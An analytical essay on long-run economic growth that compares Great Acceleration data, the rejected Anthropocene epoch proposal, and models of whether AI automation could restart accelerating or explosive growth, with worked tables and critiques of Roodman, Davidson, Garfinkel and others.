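Cement is one of Head and colleagues' main examples. The world made 5 million tonnes of it in 1900, 130 million in 1950 and 4,180 million in 2015, which was 32 times as much as in 1950. It used more cement from 2010 to 2019 than in the whole twentieth century. Annual output rose by an average of 2.5 million tonnes a year from 1900 to 1950 and by 62 million tonnes a year from 1950 to 2015, about 25 times as much.

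The growth rate of cement production fell from 6.7% a year between 1900 and 1950 to 5.5% a year between 1950 and 2015. The cement data support Head and colleagues if the question is how much rock people quarry and how much carbon dioxide they release, but they support Nielsen if the question is whether growth sped up.

Cement is a favourable example for Nielsen, though. The same calculation for other series that Head and colleagues list gives a different picture.

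| Series | 1900 | 1950 | 2015 | Growth 1900–1950, % a year | Growth 1950–2015, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 1,643 | 2,499 | 7,349 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Energy use, exajoules a year | 41 | 100 | 514 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Iron and steel, million tonnes a year | 35 | 134 | 1,160 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Copper, million tonnes a year | 0.5 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Dams | 1,587 | 7,361 | 50,346 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
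| Cement, million tonnes a year | 5 | 130 | 4,180 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Reservoir capacity, km³ | 19 | 705 | 15,534 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

Population, energy and steel grew faster after 1950 even in percentage terms. Copper and dams grew at about the same rate as before, while growth in cement and reservoirs slowed. Energy matters most because most of the other activities depend on it. The wars and the Depression lowered growth rates before 1950, as they did for world output, which makes the acceleration look larger. An average over 65 years also hides how much faster many series grew in the first two decades than later. Head and colleagues acknowledge that relative growth slowed in the 1970s.

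Forecasts of economic growth use percentage rates, so Nielsen's measure is more useful for them. In the largest series, that measure shows an increase after 1950 that had partly reversed by the 1970s.

### What global totals leave out

The 2004 graphs showed humanity as a single unit. Some scholars in the social sciences and humanities, among them Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg in 2014, objected that this hid large inequalities. Steffen and colleagues responded by splitting the data in 10 of the 12 graphs of human activity into three groups: the rich countries of the OECD, the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and all other countries.

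Most of the population growth since 1950 was outside the OECD, but in 2010 OECD countries still produced 74% of world output with 18% of the world's people. Output per person there was about 13 times as high as in the rest of the world. Steffen and colleagues conclude that, until very recently, a small fraction of humanity drove almost all of the Great Acceleration. The 74% figure probably exaggerates the gap in living standards, because the series measures output in US dollars without adjusting for lower prices in poor countries.

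The balance between rich and developing countries was already shifting. Most of the growth in fertiliser use since about 1970 has been in the BRICS countries, and most of the growth in paper, vehicles and telephones since 2000 has been outside the OECD. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, and by 2013 it emitted 7.2 tonnes per person, more than Europe's 6.8. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so the rich countries' longer history of emissions still matters.

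Splitting the world into three groups answers only part of the criticism. Each group contains both rich and poor people, and in a graph of production, a factory's output counts toward the country where it stands even if the buyers live elsewhere.

### Geologists reject the Anthropocene epoch

The graphs also became evidence in a dispute among geologists. In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which oversees the most recent part of the geological time scale, set up a working group to consider the Anthropocene as a formal unit. Crutzen had dated the start of the epoch to the steam engine, but by 2016 the working group favoured about 1950. Steffen and colleagues had called the start of the Great Acceleration "by far the most convincing" date, and noted that the first atomic bomb test, on 16 July 1945, had left fallout worldwide that could serve as a marker. In 2023 the group proposed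 to define the epoch by a layer of mud in Crawford Lake, Ontario, that contains plutonium from later bomb tests.

In March 2024 the subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and the International Union of Geological Sciences let the decision stand. The subcommission's chair and vice-chair, Jan Zalasiewicz and Martin Head, disputed the conduct of the vote. Both had signed the 2022 reply to Nielsen. Opponents of the epoch argued that people had been changing the planet since the spread of farming, and that a single human lifetime is very short for an epoch, which usually lasts millions of years. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser term for a change that happens at different times in different places. Nielsen had endorsed this idea in 2023.

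The vote decided whether geologists would add a new epoch to their time scale, and did not change the 24 series or show whether growth sped up after 1950. Head and colleagues had written two years earlier that social and economic trends were "not strictly relevant" to the formal definition, which needs evidence in rock, mud or ice. A vote in favour would not have refuted Nielsen's calculations.

*Planetary Health Check 2025*, published by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in 2025, the year after the vote, still describes the Great Acceleration as the start of "a new epoch".

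## 2019 to 2022: was the postwar period the end of a long acceleration?

Earth-system scientists date the start of an acceleration to about 1950, while some people who forecast the effects of AI think a much longer acceleration stopped around the same time. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), a blog essay by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, is a popular version of this idea. A singularity here is the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. Alexander labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

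Alexander's main graph shows how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling time falls along a nearly straight line for thousands of years, heading for zero early in the twenty-first century, and then stops falling in about 1960. Alexander explains the pattern with the same feedback between population and ideas as in Kremer's model. The feedback stopped working when richer people chose to have fewer children. In his account, machines made up for some of the missing workers but could not invent things.

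On this account, AI would matter because it could turn money into researchers again. One reader replied that AI would help human researchers long before it did research by itself. Alexander agreed but doubted that this help alone would bring back hyperbolic growth, because growth can keep speeding up only if more money always buys more research. One AI might double a scientist's progress, but a second would not triple it.

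The graph makes the break look cleaner than it was. Its horizontal axis counts the years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the 90 years from 1920 to 2010 take up as much room as the nine centuries before them. A line through the ancient data would look much the same if the date it pointed to were a century or two earlier or later. Growth has also slowed since the break, though Alexander writes that it has stayed at a constant 2% a year. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and grows about 3% now, so its doubling time has risen from 14 years to 23.

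The graph shows no change of pace at the Industrial Revolution. Christiano's explanation is that growth kept accelerating as before, until technology was improving faster than people could multiply. Population growth had absorbed nearly all the gains until then, and afterwards they began to raise incomes. In British data, the acceleration runs only from about 1650, when the worst of the plagues were over, until somewhere between 1850 and 1900. Slate Star Codex therefore dates the end of the acceleration to about 1900 for Britain and about 1960 for the world.

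### Roodman's random history

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put the idea into a statistical model. His series for world output, in 1990 prices, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure is 4 million people times the $400 a year that Maddison took as bare subsistence. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the series before then is mostly an estimate of population.

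Earlier researchers had usually fitted smooth curves to such data, which leave no room for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman borrowed a kind of mathematics that economists use for share prices, in which every moment brings a random shock and later growth starts from wherever the shock left things. The core of the model is:

growth rate = s × Y^B, plus random shocks

Y is world output, and Roodman estimates s and B from the data. As in the population formulas, any B above 0 makes output infinite at a finite date. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

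Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE to see what other histories it could have produced. In a sample of 20 runs, one economy took off by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE. The median date at which output became infinite was 1527. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs, which is a good fit. Roodman then started another 10,000 runs from actual output in 2019. The median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance that growth never runs away was about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the formula is right, and the main doubt is whether it is.

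Roodman tested the formula by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data. He then forecast output for that date and noted where the actual figure fell among the forecasts. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the post, suggests that a model with several variables might do better on both counts.

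Growth since 1990 has fallen well short of what such models imply. Davidson puts the rate they imply for today at about 7% a year, against an actual average of about 3.5% over the 20 years before 2021. The formula gives a similar figure. Without shocks, the time left until infinity is 1/(B × growth rate), so reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019. Davidson also built a version that starts from the world's actual growth rate, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later than Roodman's model does.

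Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time new technology takes to spread would be enough to keep output finite. In another version of the model, where a growing economy uses up natural resources, output takes off and then crashes. Roodman concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over long periods, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. A later version of the paper, Roodman (2026), keeps the median date of 2047 and contrasts it with the ordinary expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

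### Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data

Every estimate of this kind needs growth rates for times when nobody measured output. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) re-examined the evidence for those rates. It tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the data fit a single jump in that period at least as well as they fit a trend thousands of years long.

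The ancient figures are even less reliable than they look. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Christiano disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument but accepted this part, and one of his calculations shows how much can depend on the population estimate for the year 1. If population rose fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced a roughly 13,000-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years. The growth rate in Kremer's figures gives a rise of only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled in the next 1,500 years, that slower rate would have produced a 100-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years. Given how uncertain the early figures are, 100-fold is close enough to 40-fold that most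 of the evidence of acceleration before 1500 disappears.

Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population data up to 1700, using the same kind of formula as Roodman, and estimated an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. This rules out Kremer's simple version, in which the growth rate is proportional to population and the exponent is 1. The range includes 0, which means steady exponential growth, but its upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for output, so a milder acceleration remains possible.

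Archaeologists also estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates of bones, charcoal and other remains, since a region probably had more people in the centuries that left more dated remains. Garfinkel found that these records often show a burst of growth in a region at about the time intensive farming began. Christiano doubted that the method works when people change how they live and what they leave behind, and Garfinkel allowed about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this question. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farmers in Europe multiplied at the same rate as foragers in North America. This is a problem for Hanson's growth modes and the smooth models, since both lead one to expect faster growth among the farmers.

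Garfinkel doubted the mechanism too. Before industry, growth probably came mostly from clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and slowly improving farm practice, with invention in a smaller role. Garfinkel also pointed out a strange consequence of Kremer's theory. If the world of 10,000 BC had held today's population, its hunter-gatherers would soon have had much faster growth than we have. Roodman answered that "technology" in these models covers institutions and culture as well as tools, and that larger populations try out more ways of organising a society.

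### A smooth rise or a single jump

If growth jumped only once, around the Industrial Revolution, then steady growth since 1900 is how industrial economies behave, and nothing that happened in 1960 needs a special explanation. Garfinkel finds this plausible because farming and industrial economies differed in so many ways. Farming societies got their energy from muscles and plants, sent messages no faster than a horse or a ship, and did almost no organised research. The economic historian Robert Allen traces the change to England, where trade raised wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

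Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely, because many separate changes should add up to a gradual one unless something made them happen together. Growth did rise gradually between 1500 and 1900, the only part of the period with fairly good data. Garfinkel thought that an explanation like Allen's does link the changes. He added that the transition had no reason to be abrupt, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave world population a one-time boost after 1500.

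Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, made two technical objections that Garfinkel accepted. First, disproving an exponent of 1 does not rule out a singularity, since any exponent above 0 produces one. Second, Garfinkel had no explicit model of the random errors, and without one nobody can say exactly how much better one curve fits than another.

Both also agreed that past jumps do not rule out another. Garfinkel thought that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a forecaster who knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That is lower than the near-certainty in Roodman's model, and it does not indicate when the jump would come.

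Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, considered on Cold Takes what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He thought the past data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Even if better data showed that the fit was wrong, he argued, the prediction that AI could cause explosive growth would still stand, because it comes from standard growth models and does not depend on ancient population figures. It would lose some support, since nobody could then say that the same feedback had operated for thousands of years.

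Garfinkel's criticism seems to seriously weaken the forecast of 2047, because that date comes from extending the whole curve. It seems to weaken much less the argument that AI could restore a feedback between output and ideas, because that argument requires only that the feedback would work if it existed.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (2021) made that argument in the most detail. It starts from accumulable inputs, which grow when output grows. Capital has always been accumulable, because people can spend part of what they produce on machines and buildings. Until about 1880, population was accumulable too, and so were people's ideas, as in Kremer's model. Because every important input grew with output, growth sped up.

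From about 1880, the demographic transition in rich countries meant that more output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital alone could not keep growth speeding up, since a fixed number of workers can use only so many machines. In Davidson's view, AI that could replace human workers would make it possible to turn output into more labour again, because firms could spend it on more AI systems.

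| | Before about 1880 | Since about 1880 | If AI can replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output leads to | more capital and more people | more capital and richer people | more capital and more AI systems |
| Number of possible researchers | rises with output | depends on birth rates and education | rises with output |
| Growth | speeds up | roughly steady at the frontier | speeds up |

The theory's treatment of the period after 1880 is its main advantage over Roodman's model, which applies one formula to all of history. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post from the same research, Davidson notes that the most plausible models, in which ideas get harder to find, are consistent with steady growth since 1880. He therefore takes Roodman's forecast, whose median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, to apply to a world in which labour can be accumulated.

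### Why growth speeds up when output can buy labour

The argument depends on two properties of the production equation, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). First, doubling capital (K) and labour (L) doubles output (Y), because a second set of identical factories and workers produces as much as the first. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Second, the new factories can use the existing designs, so any improvement in technology (A) raises output further.

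Suppose first that output can buy capital but not labour. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output. If the number of workers is constant, the equation becomes:

growth of output = growth of A + α × growth of output

Solving this gives output growth equal to the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If α is 0.35 and technology improves 1% a year, output grows about 1.5% a year for as long as technology keeps improving at that rate.

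Now suppose that output can buy AI systems that do any worker's job. Capital and labour can then grow together, so we can treat them as one input, Z, and write Y = A × Z. If the economy invests a share s of its output in more Z, the amount added each year is s × A × Z. Dividing by Z gives a growth rate for Z of s × A (minus a constant for wear and tear, which I leave out here). Output therefore grows at:

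s × A + growth of A

This rate would be constant if technology stood still. But A is now part of the growth rate, so every improvement in technology makes growth permanently faster. The table assumes that s × A starts at 3% and that technology still improves 1% a year.

| Years from the start | Level of technology | Growth if output can buy labour | Growth if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 1.5% |
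| 70 | 2 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 140 | 4 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 210 | 8 | 25% | 1.5% |

Growth speeds up in this example, but it takes well over 200 years to reach 30%. It also never becomes infinite at a finite date, because technology keeps improving at its old pace. Davidson's full argument adds that AI systems would also do research, so technology would improve faster as their number grew.

The obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the American economy, research effort must grow about 3.1% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers could, because it would grow at s × A, a rate that rises as technology improves.

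How soon growth becomes explosive depends mainly on how cheaply output turns into AI labour. With Bloom's estimate and s × A starting at 3%, growth would pass 30% only after about 110 years. If s × A started at 10%, it would take a little over 30 years. The feedback makes growth rise in both cases, but growth would become explosive within most people's lifetimes only in the second.

Davidson considers whether the long acceleration could have ended because ideas got harder to find, rather than because families got smaller. In several growth models, growth would have kept speeding up through the twentieth century if population had still risen in response to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as Bloom estimates. In the same models, growth levels off after the demographic transition even if ideas stay much easier to find. Davidson therefore thinks smaller families are the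 more likely cause, but remains unsure.

### Davidson's probability

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. This estimate multiplies a chance of more than 30% that someone develops sufficiently capable AI in time by a chance of more than a third that such AI would then produce explosive growth. Both figures are lower limits, and an appendix gives a central estimate of about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. The first figure drew on forecasts of human-level AI by 2080, which ranged from about 15% in Davidson's own earlier work to about 70% in Cotra's. The second allows for bottlenecks, such as tasks that AI cannot do. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow as population growth does.

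Economists gave far lower odds. In the most thorough survey that Davidson found, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1% a year. The organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900–2000, when frontier growth was already steady. They had not asked about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

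No country has ever grown anywhere near 30% a year, which is a natural reason for their scepticism. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so someone in 1400 who ruled out growth faster than any before would have been wrong about the twentieth century.

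This reply is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the ancient figures that Garfinkel questions. Even the last of the three dates is doubtful. In Maddison's figures, growth averaged only about 2% a year from 1870 to 1950, so it first stayed above 3% during the postwar boom. Still, nobody disputes that growth rose a great deal around the Industrial Revolution, to unprecedented rates.

### Vinding's reading

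Vinding (2022), in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. World growth fell from an average of more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, while the world economy doubled about three times. In DeLong's estimates, growth had always been clearly faster after three earlier doublings, such as those from about 600 BC to 1715. Vinding takes the recent fall as weak evidence that the era of rising growth rates is over.

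The same arithmetic as for Roodman's formula shows how far the world has moved from the old curve. With B at 0.55 and growth at the 5% of the 1960s, projected output would become infinite in about 36 years, around 2000. At today's 3% growth, it would take about 60 years, until the 2080s. The projected date is now more than 80 years later than it was 60 years ago.

Slower population growth accounts for about half of the decline in world output growth between 1950–73 and 2015–25, or roughly 0.9 of about 1.8 percentage points. Alexander and Davidson would expect this, so it does not count against the idea that AI could restart the acceleration. The rest comes from slower growth in output per person, which has more to do with the end of catch-up in Japan and Europe than with slower growth at the frontier. The claim that the decline is unprecedented also depends on DeLong's ancient figures, so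 Garfinkel's doubts about them apply to Vinding's argument as much as to Roodman's.

Vinding also argues that if human thinking were the main limit on growth, growth should have risen as computers overtook people at more and more tasks. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth has slowed. Vinding concludes that many other things limit growth, including energy, equipment and the sophistication of existing tools. Davidson's answer to this kind of argument is that the tasks not yet automated hold growth back, and that full automation would remove this limit.

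Vinding also thinks physical limits are already slowing some technologies. Electric motors and power lines run at around 90% efficiency, which leaves little room to improve. A commenter objected that these examples were hand-picked. Heat pumps, by contrast, deliver about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, while the theoretical limit is about 30 when it is 10°C colder outside than inside. Vinding calls each piece of evidence weak on its own but finds the evidence as a whole fairly compelling.

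### When did the acceleration end?

The dates for the break are up to a century apart.

| Source | Date of the break | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | about 1880 to 1900 | Birth rates fell in rich countries, and frontier growth became steady |
| Slate Star Codex | about 1900 in Britain, about 1960 for the world | Doubling times stopped falling |
| Vinding | the 1960s | World growth began to decline |

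The dates differ because Davidson's refers to output per person in the richest countries, while the 1960 date refers to total world output. World output kept accelerating for longer because poorer countries were catching up and their populations were still growing faster. Alexander accepts that most new technology comes from a few rich countries, whose populations levelled off earlier than the world's. If so, the feedback from people to ideas should have weakened well before 1960.

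National figures support the earlier date. Total American output grew no faster in the postwar boom than in 1870–1913, so growth in the leading economy had stopped accelerating long before the boom. The boom came mainly from catch-up and reconstruction in other countries, so it was not the last stage of a feedback process thousands of years old. Fitting a single curve to world output treats the boom as that last stage, which makes the later slowdown look as if the world narrowly missed a singularity.

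The date of the break also affects how much evidence there is for steady growth. Christiano suggested counting history in doublings of output rather than in years, because a large economy can change faster than a small one. In Roodman's data, world output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE. About three of those doublings (a fifth) came after 1960, and about five (a third) came after 1900. The doublings since the break are evidence against acceleration, so a forecaster who simply extends past trends should be more confident that steady growth will continue if the break came in 1900 than if it came in 1960.

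But the earlier date also helps Davidson's explanation. Around 1880, birth rates in rich countries had begun to fall, which according to the theory should stop growth from accelerating. Around 1970, there were several possible causes. World population growth had just peaked, Europe and Japan were running out of American methods to copy, and the price of oil was about to quadruple. If the acceleration ended around 1970, it is much harder to tell whether a shortage of people ended it, and so whether AI workers could bring it back.

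## From 2023: could AI automation restart the acceleration?

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth from AI, and revised the review in 2024. They took up Davidson's idea that more output could again lead to more workers once AI can do people's jobs, and tried to work out how much growth each argument and objection would allow. They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if someone builds AI that can do most or all of the work people do now. They called a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but warned against high confidence that it will happen.

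### Three arguments for explosive growth

One argument for renewed acceleration is the feedback loop Davidson described, in which AI workers do research as well as production. Doubling every input doubles output even without better technology, and by Bloom's estimates for the American economy, doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 25% better than it would have been. Doubling everything therefore raises output about 2.5-fold. The extra output allows the next doubling of inputs to happen sooner than the last, so growth speeds up.

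If land or minerals are scarce, doubling workers and machines will produce less than twice the output, but growth still speeds up as long as output rises by more than about 60%.

Another argument is that the economy can grow very fast without new ideas, just by making more AI workers, if they are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. At the prices they used, hardware to match it cost about $15,000. In their model, output then grows more than 30% a year if the economy invests about 20% of what it produces, as many Western countries have.

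The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many calculations the brain does. If it does ten times as many, which is at the higher end of Carlsmith's range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, though, so a decade of further progress would cut that price to about $9,000. The world would also need many more chips, because by their estimate all existing computing hardware could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

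The remaining argument requires only a one-off jump in output. If AI took over most tasks within a decade or so, annual growth could exceed 30% for some years, even if it later returned to its old rate. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least because it depends on how much the tasks still done by people would limit output.

### Nine objections

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Does it block explosive growth? |
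|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rules would have to hold almost worldwide for decades while AI gets cheaper to train | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or machinery runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land almost a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | It would have to keep people in a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
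| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder than expected | More AI workers could be enough without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Even a quarter of all tasks would leave room for a large rise in output | Very unlikely |
| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | They could not replace workers in general | Very unlikely |
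| Physical limits | They are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

None of the nine looks likely to block explosive growth, but the overall odds are only even because any one of them would be enough. If "unlikely" means a 15% chance, "very unlikely" means 5%, and the nine are independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think they are positively correlated, which raises that figure. For example, very capable AI would help people get around several obstacles at once.

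They use the history of acceleration to set a higher starting estimate for one objection, that a new bottleneck will appear. Growth rates have risen roughly 30-fold since the farming era, and one bottleneck, population, appeared along the way. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower the figure after looking at land, energy and capital one by one. The 40% estimate also relies on ancient growth rates that Garfinkel questioned, and a single past bottleneck is very little evidence.

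Erdil and Besiroglu's precedent for regulation is weaker than it looks. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out both, and Parliament eventually gave up. England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners and never tried to stop its own factories from using it, so the episode is better evidence about export controls than about rules that keep AI out of hospitals or courtrooms. Governments did hold back nuclear power, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite attempts at control because the incentives were so strong.

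### Why a few tasks can hold back the rest

Several of the objections rest on the possibility that people remain essential for some tasks. The standard model of this comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. It builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries where productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. For example, as farming became more productive, food became so cheap that people now spend most of their money on other things, and growth depends increasingly on the industries that are hard to improve.

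How much the slow tasks hold back the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the relative price of a task falls 10%, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the others, so its share of their spending falls. At an elasticity of 2, they use about 20% more and its share rises.

In the model, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, growth can explode only once AI does every task, because the scarce human tasks would otherwise limit growth. At exactly 1, automating a large enough share of tasks is sufficient. Above 1, researchers are no longer essential, and accumulating ordinary capital would make growth explode even without AI. That hasn't happened, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues think a value below 1 is the natural case.

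### If 90% of tasks become almost free

Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each. AI then makes it possible to do 1,000 times as much of 90 tasks, while the other 10 still need people. Output rises by this factor:

(0.9 × 1,000^ρ + 0.1 × w^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 minus 1/elasticity, and w is how much more the economy does of the human tasks. If everyone stays in their old job, w is 1. If the 90 displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, w is 10. (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula becomes 1,000^0.9 × w^0.1.)

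| Substitution between tasks | Elasticity | Output rises, workers stay put | Output rises, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1/3 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| Fairly hard | 1/2 | 9.9-fold | 92-fold |
| Borderline | 1 | 501-fold | 631-fold |
| Easy | 2 | 816-fold | 828-fold |

The economy gets most of the benefit of the thousandfold gain if substitution is easy, but output only triples if substitution is hard and workers don't move to other work. World output also tripled between 1950 and 1973. If AI took the same 23 years to spread, this version of near-total automation would add about 5% a year to output, similar to growth during the postwar boom.

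In the hard case, whether people change jobs makes a tenfold difference, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they do. A 32-fold rise averages 30% a year if it takes 13 years, but only 12% if it takes 30. Millions of workers left European and Japanese farms during the postwar boom, but that took decades. If AI displaced most workers in a few years, the economy would probably start nearer the column where they stay put, and would then move towards the other column as they retrained.

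### How the order of automation changes growth

The same arithmetic explains how two centuries of automation could leave frontier growth so steady. With an elasticity of 1/2 and workers who always move to the remaining tasks, output is inversely proportional to the square of the number of tasks still left to people. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year indefinitely, even after 230 years, when only about 10 of the original 100 tasks are left to people. Aghion and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain how growth can stay steady as automation continues, though it works neatly only if automation is the sole source of progress.

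Erdil and Besiroglu consider a different pace, in which machines take over the same number of tasks each year. At one task a year, the economy behaves like this:

| Tasks left to people | Growth as the next one goes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 5 | 56% |

Growth is ordinary for decades and passes 30% only when eight tasks are left. This is why they doubt that slow automation would prevent explosive growth. But their reply assumes that AI eventually does every task. If the last 10 tasks always needed people, growth in this example would peak at 21%, and automation would then add nothing more. Most of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore about the last few tasks.

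Those tasks may be quite ordinary. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) suggest examples such as looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who also co-authored the bottleneck model, makes a similar point about research, noting that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

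### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation contributed to American growth. They estimate that machines' productivity on a given task rises at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by moving it from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

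Their results depend on estimates from ChatGPT's research tool of how many tasks firms automated. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage in the business sector could be as little as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The finding is interesting, but the 87% figure is weak evidence on its own.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with both research and production being automated, using an elasticity of 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up very slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this scenario, income becomes infinite only when the last human tasks are automated. If 5% of tasks were never automated, automating the rest would eventually raise output about 3.6-fold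 at this elasticity. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

Much depends on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies that put it between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, but Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can give more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable in the data than the tasks themselves are. If they are right, the more optimistic calculations rest on estimates that are too high.

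### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine the advances of 1925–2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. These advances include quantum theory, the structure of DNA, penicillin, the contraceptive pill, jet aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet, as well as political ideas such as universal human rights. At that speed, people would land on the Moon in mid-1929, the Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause a comparable speed-up, with a hundred years of future technological progress happening in less than ten.

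Their comparison covers the whole century and gives the postwar decades no special role, although several of the best examples come from those years, including the Moon landing, the missile crisis and the break-up of the European empires. It is more about inventions and events than economic growth. At the compressed pace, the postwar boom would last a little more than two years. A century of growth in American output per person at 2% a year would make people about seven times richer. Fitting that into a decade would require growth of 22% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold even though technology would be advancing ten times as fast.

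The argument that AI could restart the acceleration starts from research effort, which grows less than 5% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Developers have increased the computing power used in notable training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Anthropic informally estimates another threefold gain a year from improvements after training, such as giving models tools. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year.

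A small contribution that grows this fast can suddenly become dominant. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people today, and its contribution rises tenfold a year while human research grows 5% a year. Total research then rises 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third.

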